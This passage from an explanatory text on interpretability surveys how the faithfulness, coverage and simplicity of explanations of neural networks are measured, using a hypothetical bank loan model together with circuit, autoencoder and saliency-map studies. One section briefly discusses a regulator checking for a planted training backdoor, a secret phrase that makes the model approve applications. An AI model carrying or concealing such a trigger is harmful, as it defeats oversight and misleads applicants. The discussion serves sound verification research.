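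Rao's framework supports the second premise more formally. Allowing longer explanations never increases the smallest achievable error, since the shorter explanations are still available. How quickly the error falls depends on the model. For functions limited only in how steeply they can change, the length needed for a given accuracy grows exponentially with the number of inputs. A table that divides each input into ten steps has 100 entries for two inputs and ten billion for ten inputs. For a random function, any explanation much simpler than the function has substantial error. Short explanations of the loan model can be accurate only if its decisions follow some pattern.

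Jacovi and Goldberg suggest grading faithfulness either by model and task or by region of the input. A method might be faithful enough for film reviews but not for answering questions, or the bank might rely on it for salaried applicants but not for the self-employed. They left the formal definition to other researchers, and *Causal Abstraction* (2023) offers one. It treats an explanation as a small causal model and checks whether interventions on it have the same effects as matching interventions on the network. To turn this into a score, researchers have to choose how to measure similarity, which interventions to test and how often, and how to combine the results. The right choices depend on the situation, so even faithfulness alone has no single correct measure. According to *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), researchers studying large language models aim in practice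 for an approximate match of this kind.

### Why there is no single scale

People want at least three things from an explanation besides faithfulness. Coverage is the share of inputs, behaviours or parts that the explanation applies to. Depth is how far it goes into the mechanism. Sokol and Flach give the example of a light switch: one person knows that flipping it turns on the bulb, while another knows that it closes a circuit and lets a current heat the filament. Legibility is how easily the intended reader can follow the explanation.

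Suppose the bank has two explanations of its loan model. One is the rule that the model refuses anyone who has a debt ratio above 40 per cent or has made more than two late payments. The other is a circuit of 35 units that pushes the model towards refusal when a letter mentions grandchildren. The bank tests the rule by changing applications and the circuit by patching its units, and counts how often each explanation correctly predicts what the model does. The figures are invented.

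| | Rule | Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| **Faithfulness** (correct predictions) | 80% | 97% |
| **Coverage** (share of applications) | 100% | 3% |
| **Depth** | Inputs and outputs only | Internal units and connections |
| **Legibility** | Anyone can read it | Engineers can read it |

The rule has better coverage and is easier to read, but the circuit is more faithful and explains more deeply. The bank should use the rule to estimate how many people it would refuse in a recession. But the rule gives the wrong reason for the decision on the applicant whose letter mentions her grandchildren, so she needs someone to explain the circuit in plain words.

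The bank could combine the axes into one score, such as faithfulness multiplied by coverage. The rule would then score 0.80 and the circuit about 0.03, so the rule would rate about 27 times better even though it would mislead the applicant. A different formula could reverse the order, and nothing in the network determines which formula is right. No formula is needed to see that a second rule would be worse than the first if it were just as broad, deep and legible but correct in only 60 per cent of its predictions. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) recommends looking for explanations on the Pareto frontier, meaning those that can't be improved in one respect without getting worse in another.

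Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (*Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, 2025) measured a trade-off between coverage and faithfulness. They trained GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI, to add three numbers from 1 to 10. One hypothesis was that a certain layer had already added the first two numbers but not the third. They could test this by running the model on 2 + 3 + 4 and replacing the supposed subtotal, 5, with the subtotal from 6 + 1 + 5, 7. If the hypothesis was right, the model would answer 11, the sum of 7 and 4.

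In the middle layers, no single hypothesis about a partial sum was right for every input, so Pîslar and colleagues built explanations that used different hypotheses for different inputs and left some inputs unexplained. The more inputs an explanation covered, the less faithful it was. At the extreme, an explanation with no claims about the network's internal structure is perfectly faithful, because nothing in it can be wrong. The results come from one small model and two simple tasks, but this extreme case is possible for any network, so a high faithfulness score means little without the coverage.

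Simplicity can't easily be reduced to one number either. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish, among other measures, between the number of things an explanation mentions and the number of bits needed to write it down. These two measures can rank explanations differently. Suppose one sparse autoencoder describes an activation with 10 features from a dictionary of 4,096, and another uses 8 features from a dictionary of 131,072. The second description has fewer features but needs more bits. Ignoring the strengths of the features, identifying each one takes 12 bits in the smaller dictionary and 17 in the larger, so the first description takes 120 bits and the second takes 136.

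General theories of deep learning also explain different things. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) describes them as partly overlapping explanations, each with its own assumptions. For example, a theory of why training succeeds in very wide networks may not explain how networks learn features.

Some disagreements are about which explanation is correct, not about degree. Ayonrinde and Jaburi mention two research teams that studied the same mathematical task and proposed contradictory mechanisms for the same model. The rule and the circuit can both usefully describe the loan model, but two contradictory mechanisms can't both be correct, however well each scores.

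### From understood parts to understood behaviour

Coverage can refer to a network's parts or to its behaviours, and the difference between the two figures can be very large. Suppose researchers understood 90 per cent of the neurons in a network (whether anyone has done this for a real model is a separate question). Suppose also that a behaviour depends on 20 neurons, and that the researchers have a 90 per cent chance of understanding each one, independently of the others. The chance that they understand all 20 is

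0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12

or about 12 per cent. On average they would understand 18 of the 20, but for 88 per cent of such behaviours they would be missing at least one. To have a 90 per cent chance of understanding all 20, they would need to understand about 99.5 per cent of the neurons.

The assumption of independence will often be wrong. Researchers tend to study connected neurons together, so the ones they understand may cluster in the same circuits. If they understood every group of 20 either completely or not at all, they would understand 90 per cent of the behaviours. The error can also go the other way. If every group contained exactly two neurons they didn't understand, they would still understand 90 per cent of the neurons but none of the behaviours completely. So understanding 90 per cent of the neurons could mean completely understanding anywhere from 0 to 90 per cent of the behaviours, depending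 on how the gaps are distributed.

Even that range holds only if the behaviours in question use typical neurons. If a regulator asks about an unusual behaviour, it may depend on the neurons that researchers found hardest to understand.

A missing neuron may not matter, because it contributes very little or because another neuron does the same job. But it may also reverse the result, for instance by cancelling a refusal when the applicant has a guarantor. Understanding all 20 neurons separately isn't enough either, because the behaviour depends on how they work together. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare a catalogue of a model's features to a list of every beetle species in an ecosystem that leaves out how the beetles evolved or interact. Conversely, the bank's rule doesn't mention any neurons, yet 80 per cent of its predictions are correct.

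### Compact proofs

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) presents a way to measure partial understanding of a whole behaviour. The researchers trained 151 copies of a small network with one attention layer to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. On average, the copies were right on 99.92 per cent of inputs. The researchers worked out that the network attends more to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of 1, and copies the numbers it attends to.

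They then used this explanation to prove a lower bound on the network's accuracy. Without knowing the mechanism, the only way to prove such a bound is to run the network on all 64⁴ = 16,777,216 possible inputs. This gives the exact accuracy but takes a lot of computation, and it would be impossible for a large model.

Understanding the network allows shortcuts in the proof. For example, the network's structure guarantees that if it is right on certain inputs containing at most three different numbers, it is also right on every input that can be built up from them, so the proof needs to check only the simpler inputs. A shorter proof can ignore more of the network's details, such as small variations in how it distributes attention, but it has to assume that whatever it ignores reduces accuracy as much as possible. If the explanation misses something important, the guaranteed accuracy drops,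 even though the network's actual accuracy is unchanged.

| Proof | Calculations needed (approximate) | Guaranteed accuracy (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 141 trillion | 99.9% |
| Use the network's structure to check only simpler inputs | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also use the mechanism for attention and copying | 2 million | 70.2% |

The gap between 70.2 and 99.9 per cent comes from what the shortest proof in the table leaves unexplained. Other proofs of about the same length guaranteed almost nothing. Gross and colleagues also looked at proofs that treated attention as if it depended only on the size of each number. For the same length of proof, the guarantee was higher for networks in which this was closer to the truth. A more faithful explanation therefore led to a better guarantee, without anyone having to judge whether it sounded convincing.

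They also counted how many values each proof had to take from the network because the explanation didn't supply them. The count fell from about a billion for the exhaustive proof to about 8,000 for the shortest proof in the table.

Compact proofs don't produce a single scale, because the proof that guarantees 95.3 per cent is tighter than the one that guarantees 70.2 per cent, but about 16 times longer. The proofs are also very hard to apply to bigger networks. When Gross and colleagues simplified several parts of a network separately and assumed that the small errors combined in the worst way, they had to allow for a total error orders of magnitude larger than the real one, which made the guarantee worthless. They suspect there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up in practice. They suggest arguing from typical cases instead of worst cases, but this would give up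 the certainty of a proof. Ayonrinde and Jaburi regard compact proofs as a gold standard for evaluating explanations, but say nobody knows how to get informative results from them for much larger models.

### Uses that need a guarantee

With a guaranteed accuracy of 95.3 per cent, the network might still do anything on nearly 800,000 of the 16.8 million inputs. For some purposes that is as bad as having no guarantee. Suppose a regulator wants to be sure that nobody has tampered with the loan model's training so that it approves any application whose letter contains a certain odd phrase. An explanation that covers half of all possible letters wouldn't satisfy her even partly, because the phrase could be in the other half. Nor would one that covers 99 per cent, especially if whoever planted the phrase knew which letters the bank would examine.

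Rao's distinction between average and worst-case error makes the problem precise. Suppose the phrase appears in one application in a million and changes the decision there. An explanation that omits the phrase but is otherwise perfect has an average error of one in a million. Its worst-case error is as large as possible, because it predicts a refusal where the model approves. An engineer forecasting approval rates can ignore the omission, but the explanation has failed for the regulator.

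This is a good objection to presenting a partial explanation as a guarantee, but it doesn't show that interpretability is all or nothing. Bridges vary in strength, and a 40-tonne lorry still needs one that can hold 40 tonnes. Similarly, each use of an explanation has its own minimum standard. Jacovi and Goldberg already combined a scale with a threshold, since they wanted graded measures so that researchers could say when a method is faithful enough to be useful. These standards also concern different properties. The applicant needs a legible and highly faithful explanation of one decision, which doesn't have to cover anyone else's. The regulator looking for a hidden phrase needs an explanation that covers all the possible letters, but engineers can interpret it for them.

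A partial explanation can still help even if it falls short of the required standard. If engineers understand half of the model and find the phrase there, they have proved that the hidden behaviour exists, though finding nothing in that half doesn't rule it out.

Rao concludes that no regulation can secure unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people can understand and negligible error all at once. A short and exact account of everything a complicated model does is impossible, but a regulator doesn't need one to rule out a hidden phrase. If the bank never shows the letter to the model, no phrase in the letter can affect the decision, and the regulator can be certain of this without understanding any of the model's weights. The model will be less capable as a result, and Rudin's argument for building models that people can understand from the start is partly about how often that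 loss of capability is necessary. If the model does have to read letters, the regulator needs an argument that covers every letter anyone could write, because there are far too many to check one by one.

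## How is faithfulness measured, and why do the measures disagree?

Jacovi and Goldberg wanted faithfulness to be measured by degree but did not say how to calculate it. Researchers now have many formulas, most of which involve changing the input or part of the network and checking whether the output changes as the explanation implies. Two reasonable measures can still rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders.

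### Removing the cited evidence

Some explanations point to parts of the input, such as one sentence in a letter. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark for models that classify text, defined two ways to score them. If m is the probability that the model gives to its original answer, then

comprehensiveness = m(whole input) − m(input without the cited evidence)

sufficiency = m(whole input) − m(cited evidence alone)

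Removing evidence that the model relied on should greatly reduce its confidence, so a high comprehensiveness score is good. If the evidence is enough for the answer, the model should stay about as confident when it is given only that evidence, so a low sufficiency score is good.

Suppose the bank's loan model gives the applicant a refusal probability of 0.80, and the bank refuses anyone above 0.50. Explanation A cites the sentence about her grandchildren, and explanation B cites her debt ratio and late payments.

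| | A: the grandchildren | B: the debts |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal probability without the evidence | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| Refusal probability with the evidence alone | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| **Comprehensiveness** (higher is better) | 0.45 | 0.20 |
| **Sufficiency** (lower is better) | 0.05 | 0.02 |

A scores higher on comprehensiveness because the model would approve the applicant without the sentence but would still refuse her without the debts. B scores higher on sufficiency because the model would refuse someone if it knew only about their debts. Both scores are correct, but the applicant wants to know what to change, so comprehensiveness is the better guide for her.

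Real explanations can also swap ranks in this way. Attribution methods give every word a score, so someone has to decide how many words count as cited. DeYoung and colleagues averaged their results over several cut-offs, from the top 1 to the top 50 per cent of words. The table shows their results for a model that classifies film reviews. LIME fits a simple model to the network's behaviour on altered copies of the input. The last column measures how well each method's scores match the words that people had marked as evidence.

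| Method | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Match with people (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 0.129 | 0.097 | 0.417 |
| Gradient | 0.142 | 0.112 | 0.385 |
| LIME | 0.187 | 0.093 | 0.280 |
| Random scores | 0.058 | 0.330 | 0.259 |

The gradient scores slightly better than attention on comprehensiveness and slightly worse on sufficiency. LIME scores better than either on both measures of faithfulness, but its explanations match people's much less closely than theirs do. DeYoung and colleagues did not claim to have found the best metrics, and they declined to favour any one metric in their rankings.

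Both measures ignore the size of an attribution once a word has made the cut. Another measure, infidelity, uses the sizes. It treats the attributions as a forecast of how much the output will change when the input changes:

infidelity = average of (predicted change − actual change)²

*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) gives an example in which infidelity disagrees with both of the other measures. Its imaginary model has four features and outputs 20 when all four are present. Removing one feature at a time lowers the output by 12, 3, 2 and 1. Infidelity is calculated from these single removals. For the other two measures, each explanation cites the two features with the highest attributions.

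| Attributions to the four features | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

A different set of attributions scores best on each measure. The attributions in the top row exactly predict the effect of removing any single feature, but the two features they rank highest produce an output of only 1 by themselves. Because the features interact, their individual effects are a poor guide to the effect of two together.

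### What it means to remove something

All three measures involve removing part of the input, and the result may be unlike anything in the model's training data. A letter with one sentence missing still reads like a letter, but if it is cut down to five words, the model's output may have more to do with the strangeness of the text than with the missing evidence.

It isn't even clear what removal means for a number on a form. If the bank sets the applicant's debt ratio to zero, the model's input describes someone with no debt, which counts strongly in her favor. If the bank uses the average ratio instead, the input describes someone with a typical debt ratio. The two replacements will probably produce different drops in the refusal probability, and so different comprehensiveness scores for any explanation that cites the debt ratio. Researchers call the replacement value the baseline.

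Hooker and colleagues proposed a way round the problem of strange inputs in 2019. Their method, ROAR (short for "remove and retrain"), removes the features that an attribution method ranks highest from all the training and test data, trains a new network on what is left, and measures how much accuracy falls:

ROAR score = accuracy before removal − accuracy of the retrained network

The new network was trained on inputs with gaps, so they are no longer unfamiliar to it. But it is also a different network from the one being explained. Suppose the original loan model relied on the debt ratio, and the applicants' monthly repayments contain much the same information. The retrained network can learn to use the repayments instead, so its accuracy will hardly fall. ROAR would then give a low score to a correct explanation of the original model. This is because ROAR tests whether the data contain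 a substitute for the cited evidence, whereas comprehensiveness tests whether the original model could already use one.

The choice of faithfulness measure matters more because attribution methods often disagree. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues asked data scientists what they count as a disagreement between explanations, and used the answers to define measures of disagreement. One is the share of top-ranked features that two methods have in common. If one method's top three are debt ratio, late payments and income, and another's are debt ratio, income and age of accounts, they agree on two out of three. They compared six methods on four real datasets and found that the methods often disagreed about the same prediction. The data scientists often settled such disagreements with ad hoc rules of thumb. A faithfulness measure is supposed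 to replace those rules, but someone still has to choose which measure to use.

### Scoring a circuit

To test explanations of a network's internals, researchers remove activations instead of words. The most studied example is a circuit in GPT-2 small that Wang and colleagues described in 2023. The circuit completes sentences such as "After Anna and Tom arrived at the office, Tom handed a letter to", where the next word should be "Anna". Anna is the indirect object, so the task is known as indirect object identification.

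Before a language model produces probabilities, it gives every possible next token a raw score called a logit. The logit for "Anna" minus the logit for "Tom" shows how strongly the model prefers the right name. To score the circuit, Wang and colleagues ablated everything outside it and calculated

faithfulness = logit difference with the circuit alone ÷ logit difference with the full model

They got 87 per cent. They also asked for two other properties, because a circuit can reproduce the output and still be a poor account of the mechanism. F(C) is the logit difference of the circuit C alone, F(M) is the logit difference of the full model M, and K is any set of parts from the circuit.

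- **Completeness** requires the circuit and the model to stay alike when both lose the same parts, so |F(C without K) − F(M without K)| should be small for every K.
- **Minimality** requires every part to earn its place. For each part v, there should be some K for which removing v as well makes a large difference to F(C without K).

Suppose again that two parts of the loan network each carry the signal "high debt", and either can trigger a refusal. A circuit that contains only one of them is faithful, since it refuses the same people as the full network. But it isn't complete, because if the bank removes that part from both the circuit and the full network, the circuit stops refusing while the network keeps refusing. Adding the other part makes the circuit complete. The definition of minimality allows this addition because removing the second part makes a large difference once the first is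 gone, even though it makes none while the first is there.

The whole network is always perfectly faithful and complete, so these two properties mean little unless the circuit is also small. Nobody can check every subset K of a sizable circuit's parts, since even 26 parts have about 67 million subsets.

### How much of the 87 per cent belongs to the circuit?

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, took this circuit and changed only the way of scoring it. Wang and colleagues had replaced each ablated activation with its average over sentences containing three unrelated names. This removes the information about who gave what to whom and keeps what all such sentences have in common. Each of the following changes moved the score:

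- Ablating connections between parts, instead of whole parts, gave much higher scores.
- Replacing activations with ones from a single other sentence, instead of an average, gave lower scores, clearly so when the researchers ablated whole parts.
- Ablating at every word, instead of sparing the positions at which the circuit is supposed to work, also gave lower scores.
- Averaging over more sentences gave higher scores.

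The circuit consists of particular connections at particular positions in the sentence. Scoring exactly those connections at those positions gave a median well above 100 per cent, meaning the circuit alone favoured the right name more strongly than the full model did. Miller and colleagues say such figures would have made Wang and colleagues much less confident in the circuit, and might have led them to include different connections.

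The faithfulness score even depends on when the averaging is done. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two sentences are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 2 and 1.5. Averaging the logit differences before dividing gives 1.75 ÷ 2.5, or 70 per cent. Averaging the percentages for each sentence gives (50 + 150) ÷ 2, or 100 per cent. Wang and colleagues used the first method, and Miller and colleagues found that the second gave substantially higher figures for the real circuit.

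The example also shows how an average can hide failures, since the circuit scores 100 per cent without matching the model on either sentence. The real circuit's scores on individual sentences varied widely, and a few reached tens of thousands of per cent. Miller and colleagues therefore want researchers to report the worst cases as well as the average.

Miller and colleagues argue that many of these scoring choices have no right answer, because the ablation helps to define the task. They show this with a tiny network that was compiled from written code, so its workings are known exactly. At each position, the network outputs the proportion of characters so far that are an "x". One of its connections carries only information about position. Replacing that connection's activation with one from another input changes nothing, because the position information is the same for every input. Replacing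 it with zeros destroys the information, and the network fails. The connection is therefore part of the circuit if ablation means setting activations to zero, but not if it means swapping in activations from another input.

Earlier researchers tested three automatic circuit-finding methods on this network, and the methods seemed to fall short. The researchers had taken the version of the circuit with the connection as the correct answer, but the methods worked by replacing activations with ones from other inputs. When Miller and colleagues changed the correct answer to match that kind of replacement, and had all three methods score connections, the methods recovered the circuit perfectly.

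The same choice between zeros and averages arises for the sentence about Anna and Tom. Zeros would remove whatever makes the model predict that a name comes next, so a circuit has to include that mechanism to pass. Averages over similar sentences leave the mechanism working, so the circuit only has to determine which name comes next. Both are reasonable things to explain, but they are different. Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had used the same method throughout.

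### Scoring a dictionary of features

A sparse autoencoder rewrites activations as a combination of features, and the rewriting loses something. To measure how much, researchers put the reconstructed activations back into the model and see how much worse it gets at predicting text. The measure of error is the loss, which is higher the less probability the model gives to the token that actually comes next. The usual score compares the damage done by the reconstruction with the damage done by removing the activations altogether:

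share of loss recovered = (loss with ablation − loss with reconstruction) ÷ (loss with ablation − original loss)

Suppose the original loss is 3.0 and the loss with reconstructed activations is 3.35. The score still depends on which ablation the researchers use.

| Ablation | Loss with ablation | Calculation | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set the activations to zero | 10 | (10 − 3.35) ÷ (10 − 3.0) | 95% |
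| Set them to their average | 5 | (5 − 3.35) ÷ (5 − 3.0) | 82.5% |

Both rows describe the same autoencoder, which adds 0.35 to the model's loss whichever ablation is used. If the loss uses natural logarithms, as it normally does, the model typically gives the correct next token about 30 per cent less probability than it does without the autoencoder. Replacing activations with zeros disrupts the model more than replacing them with averages, so it makes the reconstruction look better by comparison. Two companies with equally good dictionaries could therefore report 95 and 82.5 per cent, and a company with a worse dictionary could easily report a higher figure than one with a better dictionary.

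Both figures are also averages over all the test text, so they can hide a rare failure, as Rao's average error can. If the reconstruction raises the loss by 5 on one token in every 10,000, the average loss rises by 0.0005, and the share recovered against zeros falls by less than a hundredth of a percentage point.

### A common benchmark

One response to this variety is to make everyone take the same test. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which fixes the models, the tasks and the replacement inputs. The four models range from GPT-2 small to Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights. The tasks include indirect objects, two-digit arithmetic and multiple-choice questions. For circuits, the benchmark's basic formula has the same shape as the share of loss recovered:

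f = (m(circuit) − m(everything ablated)) ÷ (m(full model) − m(everything ablated))

Here m is a logit difference, and f is 0 when the circuit recovers nothing and 1 when it matches the model. Since f depends on the circuit's size, the benchmark calculates it for ten sizes, from 0.1 per cent of the network's connections to all of them, and plots a curve.

Mueller and colleagues found that researchers had been using the word "faithfulness" for two different goals, so they computed two scores from the curve. The performance ratio is the area under the curve, and it is higher for circuits that do the task well, even better than the full model. The model distance is the area between the curve and the line f = 1, and it is closer to 0, the best score, for circuits that behave like the full model, including its faults. An engineer looking for the parts that help the loan model predict repayment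 would use the ratio, while a regulator who wants to know why the model treats some applicants unfairly would use the distance.

EAP-IG-inputs was the best method on average by both scores. It uses gradients to estimate how much patching each connection would change the output, which is far quicker than patching them all. The table gives the model distance for several methods on the indirect-object task. For the last column, Mueller and colleagues trained a small network to use a known circuit and measured how well each method ranked that circuit's connections above the rest.

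| Method | Distance, GPT-2 small (lower is better) | Distance, Qwen-2.5 (lower is better) | Finding a known circuit (1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.44 |
| Patching each connection | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.28 |
| EAP-IG-inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.71 |
| EAP-IG-activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| Information flow routes | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.71 |

Patching each connection did badly in two of the three columns, even though it is the exact calculation that the two EAP-IG methods approximate. It is so slow that Mueller and colleagues ran it on fewer examples, and it tests connections one at a time, which may not predict the effect of removing many together. Information flow routes, a method that doesn't intervene on the network, found the known circuit as well as EAP-IG-inputs did, but its circuits for the other two models were far less faithful. So a good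 distance score on one model doesn't guarantee that a method finds the true mechanism in another.

The benchmark's two scores can also rank methods in opposite orders. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition in which three teams entered eight new circuit methods. On multiple-choice questions with Llama 3.1, one entry beat a simple gradient-based method on the performance ratio, by 1.22 to 1.00, but did much worse on the model distance, where lower is better, scoring 0.45 against 0.09.

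The two scores also don't necessarily describe the same circuits. For GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task, Arad and colleagues list EAP-IG-inputs with a ratio of 1.85 and a distance of 0.03. If f averages 1.85 across circuit sizes, its average distance from 1 must be at least 0.85. The method must therefore have produced one set of circuits for the ratio and another for the distance, so the two figures are not properties of a single circuit.

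Another part of the benchmark tests whether methods can find a concept inside the network, much as Pîslar and colleagues tested for a subtotal. If the model adds 17 and 25 by carrying a one, replacing that carry with the zero from 30 + 47 should change the answer from 42 to 32. The score is the percentage of such predictions that are correct. On this task, no method did better than chance with Gemma 2, a small model from Google, and the results for Llama 3.1 were weak. The methods may have failed to find the carry, or the models may not add by carrying a one.

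Distributed alignment search, which learns where to look by training on the researchers' hypothesis, usually did best across the tasks. Features from sparse autoencoders did no better than ordinary neurons. This result counts against using these features to locate a concept researchers already have in mind, but the tasks didn't test how well the features help find concepts nobody had thought of.

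Even this ranking depends on whether one averages over the layers or takes each method's best layer. On multiple-choice questions with Gemma 2, distributed alignment search found the answer letter with 95 per cent accuracy averaged over the layers, compared with 61 per cent for swapping the entire list of activations. At each method's best layer, the full swap scored 100 per cent and distributed alignment search 97.

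### Testing explanations on people

All of these measures leave out the reader. Simulatability puts the reader back in, by testing whether an explanation helps people predict what the model will do. (Lipton used the word differently, for models whose whole calculation a person can step through.) The experimenter asks people to predict the model's outputs on new inputs, with and without explanations:

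gain in simulatability = accuracy with explanations − accuracy without them

If loan officers can predict 70 per cent of the model's decisions on new applications, and 85 per cent after reading explanations of some earlier decisions, the gain is 15 percentage points. The officers have to predict what the model does, even when it is wrong. Otherwise the test measures whether explanations help people make good decisions, and unfaithful explanations can also do that. The applications have to be new because an explanation that begins "Refused because" reveals the decision.

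The gain also depends on the baseline, which is how well people predict the model's outputs without the explanation. If the model refuses 95 per cent of applicants, someone who always guesses "refuse" is right 95 per cent of the time, so no explanation can add more than 5 percentage points. The choice of participants matters too, since a circuit diagram might help engineers but not applicants. Even a high gain is evidence only about the model's outputs, not about the mechanism that produces them.

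Testing an explanation's predictions is useful only if the test inputs could show that the explanation is wrong. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, imagine a model that translates from English into Spanish, where the word for "doctor" has a masculine and a feminine form. One neuron makes the model choose the masculine. In the training data, every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor, so "this neuron responds to doctors" and "this neuron responds to men" make the same predictions on that data. Only the first implies that the model is biased. Distinguishing the two explanations requires inputs unlike the training data, such as a sentence about a man who isn't a doctor.

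### An unfinished definition

Some researchers have concluded from this disagreement that the measures don't work. Shanklin and colleagues quote Miró-Nicolau and colleagues, who judged some measures "not reliable enough to be used in real scenarios". Shanklin and colleagues instead think most of the disagreement arises because faithfulness is an incompletely specified relation between a model and an explanation.

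To show this, they rewrite eight measures for input attributions and selected evidence in a common form with three parts:

1. **Comparisons:** which altered inputs to try. Comprehensiveness uses one, the input without the cited evidence.
2. **Assessment:** what counts as a good response from the model. For comprehensiveness, a large drop in the output is good.
3. **Aggregation:** how to combine the results. Most measures take an average, but one uses a correlation.

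Fixing these three parts, which Shanklin and colleagues call a specification, gives a definite answer to how faithful an explanation is. The eight measures define these parts differently. Some test whether the attributions predict changes in the output, some whether the output depends on the cited evidence, and some whether that evidence is enough to produce the output.

They consider two other reasons the measures might disagree. People might have different ideas of what faithfulness is, as they do about fairness. Or the measures might measure the same quantity imperfectly, like two thermometers that differ by a degree. The second reason doesn't fit the debt example, where the model's outputs contain no error and comprehensiveness and sufficiency measure different things.

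Shanklin and colleagues are less convincing when they argue against the idea that the measures reflect rival concepts of faithfulness. Their evidence is that all eight measures judge an explanation by the model's outputs on the original and altered inputs, but their framework admits only measures that do so. It excludes ROAR, for example, because ROAR changes the model. Someone who believes that a faithful explanation has to match the network's internal computation would reject all eight measures. Shanklin and colleagues acknowledge these limits and restrict their claim to explanations that score or select parts of an input.

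They have a better argument that doesn't need the framework. Only a claim can be accurate or inaccurate, and an attribution can be read as several different claims. "Debt ratio: 0.6" could mean that the refusal would disappear without the debt ratio, that the debt ratio alone would produce it, or that the debt ratio matters more than anything else. Some of these claims can be true while others are false, so we can't judge whether the explanation is faithful until someone chooses between them. Miller and colleagues reached much the same view about circuits by experiment.

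A faithfulness score therefore means little without its specification. A reader who sees "87 per cent faithful" needs to know which behaviour and inputs the figure covers, what the researchers removed, what they put in its place, how they measured the output and how they averaged. Those details let other people repeat the measurement, compare it with others made in the same way, and argue about whether it suits the purpose. A company that left them out could try several specifications and publish the highest score.

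### A bank's reasons for refusal

How an explanation will be used can settle some of these choices. Shanklin and colleagues test this on a procedure for choosing which reasons to give refused applicants. US law requires lenders to state the principal reasons. Nair and colleagues at the US bank Wells Fargo proposed the procedure, and the bank later applied for a patent on it. The procedure compares the applicant with a reference profile that the model would approve, then divides the difference between their scores among factors such as credit history. The factors with the largest shares become the stated reasons.

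The choice of reference can change the reasons given for a refusal. Suppose a high score means refusal, and the score adds 0.5 for each late payment and 0.04 for each percentage point of debt ratio. The applicant has two late payments and a debt ratio of 45 per cent.

| Reference profile | Share due to late payments | Share due to debt ratio | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| No late payments, ratio of 10% | 1.0 | 1.4 | Debt ratio |
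| No late payments, ratio of 40% | 1.0 | 0.2 | Late payments |

Nair and colleagues illustrate their procedure with a reference that is better than most applicants on every factor, though they allow others. Shanklin and colleagues argue for a reference close to the approval threshold. The notice is supposed to explain why the bank refused the applicant instead of approving her, and to show her where she fell short. One example method in the official guidance also compares applicants with those who only just passed.

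It is harder to divide a change in score among factors that act together. The procedure uses Shapley values, a method from game theory. It switches the factors one at a time from the reference profile's values to the applicant's, records how much each switch changes the score, and averages the changes over every possible order. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and heavy use of available credit together add 4 to the score, but only when both are present. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, each independently. Whichever interacting factor is switched second gets the whole 4, so each gets 2 on average. A notice with room for two reasons will therefore name the missed payments and the inquiries.

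Yet correcting either the credit history or the credit use would lower the score by 4, more than correcting anything on the notice. If the bank had recorded the applicant's credit use wrongly, the notice would give her no reason to check it. The bank could instead rank the factors by how much correcting each one alone would lower the score. But if a penalty applies when either of two factors is bad, and both are, correcting only one would not change the score, so the notice would mention neither.

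Shanklin and colleagues leave this choice open. Sharing out joint effects avoids counting the same 4 points twice, while ranking by single corrections is often more useful to the applicant. The guidance requires the bank to disclose the principal reasons but prescribes no single method for selecting them. The bank could defend either rule, but nobody can test its claim to have named the principal reasons until the bank says which rule it used and which reference it chose.

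## How can a false explanation pass these tests?

A bank's explanation can be false even if the bank chooses a measure, publishes the full specification and reports a high score. Researchers have found several ways this happens, often by running an explanation method on a case where they already knew the right answer, such as a network that had learned nothing.

### Maps that ignore the network

A saliency map is an attribution for an image. It scores every pixel and shows the scores as a picture. If the map for a photograph of a bird outlines the bird, that doesn't establish that the network relied on the bird. An edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness without using a network, also outlines the bird. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) found that some popular saliency methods produce pictures strikingly similar to an edge detector's.

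Researchers tested whether the methods depend on what the network has learned by replacing its trained weights with random ones, a few layers at a time, starting with the layers nearest the output. They made a new map at each step. A map that reflects what the network learned should change, and maps of the plain gradient did. Guided backpropagation, which produces cleaner pictures by discarding negative values as it works back through the network, gave practically the same map even when all the weights were random.

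In a second test, "Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" shuffled the labels of the training images and trained new networks on them. These networks memorised over 95 per cent of the shuffled labels but did no better than chance on new images. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, although the networks had learned nothing general about which shapes go with which labels.

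Other methods failed less obviously. Several roughly multiply each pixel's gradient by its brightness. If a white digit is on a black background, every background pixel is 0, so its product is also 0, and the digit's shape appears in the map whatever the network does. One such method, integrated gradients, still showed the outline of a bird after Adebayo and colleagues had randomised many layers. The signs of the scores, which show whether a pixel counted for or against the answer, changed almost immediately, but someone who only glanced at the picture would have missed this.

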